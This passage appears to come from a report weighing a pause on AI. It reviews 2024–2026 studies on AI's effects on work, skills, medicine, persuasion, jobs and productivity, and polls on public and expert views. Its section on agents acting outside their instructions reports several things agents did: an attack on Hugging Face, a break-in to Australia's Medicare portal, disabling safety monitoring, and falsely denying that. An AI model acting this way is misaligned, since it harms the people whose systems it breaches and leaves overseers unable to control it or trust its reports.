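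*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points with AI and calls the result synergy. This need not contradict the finding above, because the paper compares people with AI to people without it, and Vaccaro and colleagues also find a gain on that comparison. The paper also reports that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

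Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI. The split in the 2024 results is a problem for this prediction, because a supervisor improves the work only while they notice things the AI misses. Once the AI is clearly better, an employer who keeps the supervisor may be paying for worse results. Society might still want a human judge or police commander, but it would have to accept some extra mistakes.

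*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test of human supervision that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple chats, while 345 others worked without it. Chats became shorter, but customers rated the chats the agent could take noticeably lower. Workers took over well when the agent had met a technical problem it couldn't solve, but did worse when the customer was already annoyed, partly because they made less effort and sent fewer messages. They also gave more attention to the chats the agent couldn't take, so service quality barely changed overall. Today's agents are far better and would need help less often, but their supervisors would then have less practice at taking over.

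### What people can do without it

In early 2025 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran an experiment that sceptics of AI still cite. It covered 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty include no effect.

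METR considers the second result unreliable because some programmers refused to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The experiment therefore probably missed the work on which AI helped most. Their reluctance also shows how quickly people come to rely on a tool. Reversing AI, unlike pausing it, would mean taking it away from workers like these.

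AI can also let people do work they never trained for. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. On tasks beyond their training, apprentices with AI did 26 to 31 percentage points better than those without it, and they understood the tasks no less well immediately afterwards. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports less even gains in an experiment with 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at every task, but they did worse work when the task was to acquire knowledge.

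It is harder to establish whether people keep their own skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve a dozen fraction problems, gave some of them access to GPT-5, and then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, those who had used AI got 57% right and the others 74%. Part of that gap arose because the design screened out weak participants only if they had no AI. In a second experiment that fixed this, the scores were 71% and 77%. People who had asked the AI for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints, though participants chose how to use it. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for correct answers, so irritation at losing the tool may explain some of the lower scores.

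A longer trial with professionals is more encouraging, at least for senior ones. David Autor of MIT and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that AI improved their drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The researchers then tested the lawyers' judgement without AI. Senior lawyers who had used it did better than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did neither better nor worse on average, but more of them scored well and more scored badly, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*. Firms presumably want juniors to become seniors, so the lack of an average gain still matters. Only 91 lawyers finished the trial, so the groups were small, and Google has an interest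 in the result.

### Patients

AI looks most impressive in medicine when it is tested without patients. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a chatbot chose the right diagnosis for 77.5% of written cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an AI assistant for clinicians on 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the rest. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The assistant cost four cents a consultation and improved notes and treatment plans, but most patients would have been fine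 without it, which left little room to reduce failures.

The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most urgent warnings and rated about 92% of its advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed it in only about a fifth of cases, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified.

The best medical result comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Slightly fewer cancers turned up between screenings with the software, though that difference could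 be due to chance. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The Swedish trial began in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A pause on frontier AI would not affect this kind of software, so the software's benefits are a poor argument against a pause.

### Persuasion

AI can now change people's minds better than expert humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much their ratings changed compared with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

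| Human persuader | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive because it wrote more and faster. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to change opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation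 by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

When the researchers followed up with participants, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared within five months.

Few people, moreover, set out to be persuaded in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some people's chatbots began to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot could mention the subject only in passing and when it came up naturally. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote,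 while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the chatbot having few chances to raise basic income. They had to add economic news and suggested topics partway through, and even then 40% of the group never saw an argument about it. But passing remarks evidently also persuade much less than a proper argument, because even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, they moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

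This is reassuring about a company that secretly wants to influence one policy. It is less reassuring about the cultural drift that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people spend years hearing about most subjects through AI. An owner who didn't mind being caught could also go beyond passing remarks.

### Fewer first jobs

Employment data cover millions of people, but nobody chose at random which jobs AI would affect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from the American company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. Total employment at the firms in their sample had risen 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen 4%.

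People aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so their employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Basic pay has hardly moved, whereas the handloom weavers' pay collapsed. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude similarly described few layoffs but less hiring.

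Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms. But it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, which we wouldn't expect if interest rates or education explained the gap.

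AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much. Even a modest effect would matter in the long run, because people gain experience by working in junior jobs. The patent trial suggests that AI makes experienced lawyers more valuable. If firms respond by training fewer beginners, each firm saves money, but eventually they all run short of senior staff, unless AI can replace senior staff too.

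### Productivity and the share going to workers

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming is not rising unusually fast, which suggests that AI is not yet transforming the economy. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew 2.1% from a year before, at the low end of the range of growth rates for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, but that increase comes from spending on AI rather than from using it.

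National averages could hide gains in a few industries. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising quickly in a handful of industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary cost-cutting. The article also cites Goldman Sachs research suggesting that wider job losses tend to wait for a recession, so they may be hard to detect while growth is strong. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also keep the national effect small for now.

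Workers' share of the economy has fallen to a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). (Restrepo's figure of around 60% uses a broader measure of labour income.) Restrepo's model predicts a falling share in an economy where AI can do all the work, but the American share had been drifting down for decades before chatbots. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably have jumped too. AI may instead have contributed by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing. Allen and Crafts still disagree about labour's share in 1840, so economists are unlikely to agree quickly about 2026.

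### Driverless cars and new drugs

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports the clearest benefit to the public. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself and chose the human drivers for comparison, but an error in that choice would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. The analysis can't show much about deaths, because American roads have roughly one death every 80 million miles, so even human drivers would have caused only a few over that distance.

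A self-driving car can be safer than human drivers on average and still make mistakes that few of them would. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a closed construction area and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The company says nobody was hurt. It stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Withdrawing AI from this one setting was easy because a single company controls the cars and passengers had other ways to travel.

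The medical benefits that supporters of fast development most often mention are further off. On 9 September Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. For this one drug, the last stage would take up a good part of the five to ten years in which Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases.

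### Agents outside their instructions

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, hurting nobody and doing little damage. It was the best known of many such incidents that year. Amodei calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" because individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

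In June another OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of this only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying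 explanation. An agent trained to finish tasks might well remove an obstacle without any wish to escape control, but that is less reassuring when the obstacle is safety monitoring.

The number 19 can't show whether agents are becoming more or less reliable. It includes only the incidents that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, and we don't know how many agents the company ran without trouble. A developer that looks harder for incidents and discloses more of them will appear worse than one that doesn't. Incidents can also stay hidden for a long time, even from their victims, as the Australian case shows.

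The cases show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated failure. They did little harm, but that is weak evidence about the stronger agents Amodei fears. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models are becoming harder to oversee. A fall in reported incidents next year therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that agents were behaving better.

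## What the public and experts want

In an Associated Press-NORC Center poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

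Other pollsters get similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share holding that view at 63% in February. A YouGov poll for the Economist put it at 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown came between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, and the figure barely changed. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the comparison could hide a small shift.

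"Too fast" is a complaint, and it could lead someone to want AI slowed a little or stopped altogether.

### Slow down, pause or ban

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that models will act on their own to harm people. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

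A pause is popular, and it kept majority support when pollsters reworded the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked one group of Americans, without giving any background, about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 58% supported it. Support was 61% in a second group, which first read that technology leaders had called for a pause, and 60% in a third, which first read arguments on both sides. When the research group Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording and let people choose a neutral answer, support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

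Later polls asked about pauses that could last longer than six months. In summer 2025 Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts wanted a temporary halt to work on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until regulations were stronger. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% were in favour and 16% against. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, and the phrase "until proven safe" makes opposing it sound reckless, but Verasight found almost the same level of support without that phrase.

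Much of the opposition to advanced AI seems to be conditional. Asked about AI as good as human experts, 17% of the institute's respondents said nobody should ever develop it, while another 40% wanted development to stop until it is safe and controllable. Unconditional opposition is higher for superintelligence. In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

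Polls on whole bills are harder to interpret because a single figure can't show which part people liked. For example, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes majority support for a bill that would pause some AI work and ban superintelligence.

People's answers depend far more on the alternative they are offered than on the word used. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

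| Policy | Support | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 21% | Mandatory safety standards | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | 57% | Data centres with no AI rules | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | 38% | Data centres with AI guardrails | 47% |

Support for the data centre ban fell 19 points when the alternative was improved, even though the ban's wording stayed the same. Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell 42 points. That ban was strictly a pause, since it would have lasted only until research proved the systems safe.

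The two thirds of voters who did not choose a pause were not necessarily rejecting one, because the safety standards on offer included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. Anyone who believes companies can build such guardrails has little reason to want a ban, but nobody yet knows how to build them for superintelligence. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People tend to agree with statements like that, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, the two results are consistent if voters want safeguards first and would accept a halt if the safeguards don't work.

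### Adding a cost or a rival

Most of these questions don't mention the drawbacks of slowing AI. When pollsters do mention one, a majority usually still favours going slower. In May 2025, 77% of Americans said companies should take AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if breakthroughs came later, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if that meant making mistakes.

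Most voters also prefer caution to speed when pollsters mention competition with China. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully to manage its risks, while two in ten preferred to go fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

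Most voters in an earlier Change Research poll wanted to keep the lead over China in AI and to slow China's progress, but they rank this below keeping AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said that human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and slightly under half said so about competing with China.

These results show that a majority can hold when the question mentions China, but not how much support the mention takes away. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask one random group the question with China in it and another the same question without it. The wording is also vague about what people would give up, since "breakthroughs" could mean anything. When Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, 48% named curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their three biggest hopes for AI, by far the most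 popular answer, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independence*. A question that set a two-year pause against a cancer treatment arriving two years later would be a much harder test of support.

In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its use. This suggests that telling people about AI's benefits can change their opinions, and both sides of the debate have plenty of money to spend on persuasion.

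### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this polling is American, which is a serious gap because a joint pause would also need China. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* asked students at elite Chinese universities about the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. They were less keen on a pause than Americans in the YouGov and Rethink Priorities polls. But these students are not typical of the Chinese public, and some presumably hope to work in AI.

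*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about military AI rather than a pause. People who saw AI as beneficial were much more willing to support its military use. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. The survey doesn't establish why, but one possibility is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it, which is the fear that drives the race between states. If so, publicity about AI's dangers could increase support for racing as well as for stopping.

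### What experts expect

AI researchers have been much less likely than the public to want AI slowed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents said what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Because of that assumption, fear of falling behind rivals can't explain why so few chose slower. Yet 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

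Researchers and the public also differ over AI that could have feelings or other experiences. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the public on average leaned slightly towards governments discouraging such AI, while researchers leaned against governments discouraging it. On average, neither group wanted governments to encourage such AI.

Wording affects experts' answers too. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast.

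The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

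Strictly, those are the years in which panellists expect most of the panel to *agree* that such AI exists, and experts might take years to agree. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that critics objected to an earlier question that asked people to predict the panel's opinion, and that the institute revised its report.

On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. They gave another 35% chance that it will matter more, on the scale of farming or even the rise of humans.

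So far, AI has tended to progress faster than the panel predicted. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Neither case refutes the forecast of 2050, which is for a much more demanding milestone, but anyone planning a pause around that date should allow for the milestone arriving earlier.

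### How expectations affect views on a pause

People inside AI companies expect much faster progress than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think that by then AI could handle four fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs.

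The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, so the staff don't seem to have a more optimistic view of how the labour market works. But they have seen AI save more time, perhaps because it is best at the kind of work they do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public say it cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less.

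If the public shared the staff's forecasts, it would probably expect far more unemployment, and support for a pause might well rise. A pause seems less urgent to people who expect AI later, because halting in 2027 would mean giving up years of benefits to guard against a danger in the 2040s.

Different forecasts of AI progress can't be the main source of disagreement, because the public expects slower progress than Anthropic's staff and still thinks AI is going too fast. People also disagree about whether the result will be good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Expecting powerful AI sooner pushes optimists and pessimists further apart on whether to pause. An optimist who expects it in 2030 loses more from a pause than one who expects it in 2050, while a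 pessimist who expects it in 2030 has more reason to want a pause immediately.

The public's forecasts are not very consistent. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% of workers who expect AI to do most of their job by 2030. Many people may never have thought about the question before a pollster asked.

### Wishes, votes and habits

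A steady majority matters in a democracy. Politicians who call for full speed can't claim that the public wants it, since only 8% of respondents told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. But polls can't show that a pause would make AI safer or that China would join one. They also can't refute the senators and witnesses who called AI unstoppable, although they do remove one excuse for not trying to stop it.

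Polls are also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. People can tell a pollster they want AI slowed without giving anything up, and may still choose a candidate on taxes or abortion. They may also not know whom to choose on AI, since 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle it well. The November votes against data centres show that some people will act, though not necessarily to slow AI.

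Quinnipiac University (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinions of it got worse. In March 2026, 51% said they had used it to research topics they were curious about. Gallup found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told Wiblin that people are willing to hand AI their daily chores but worry about what it will do to society.

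Someone can sensibly use ChatGPT while wanting a rule that binds every AI company, because giving it up alone would put them behind at work and barely slow AI. A pause on more capable models would also leave them with the chatbot they already have. Wanting a reversal while relying on AI every day is harder to defend. Support for a reversal might shrink if pollsters asked people to give up the tools they already use, as the reluctance of METR's programmers suggests.
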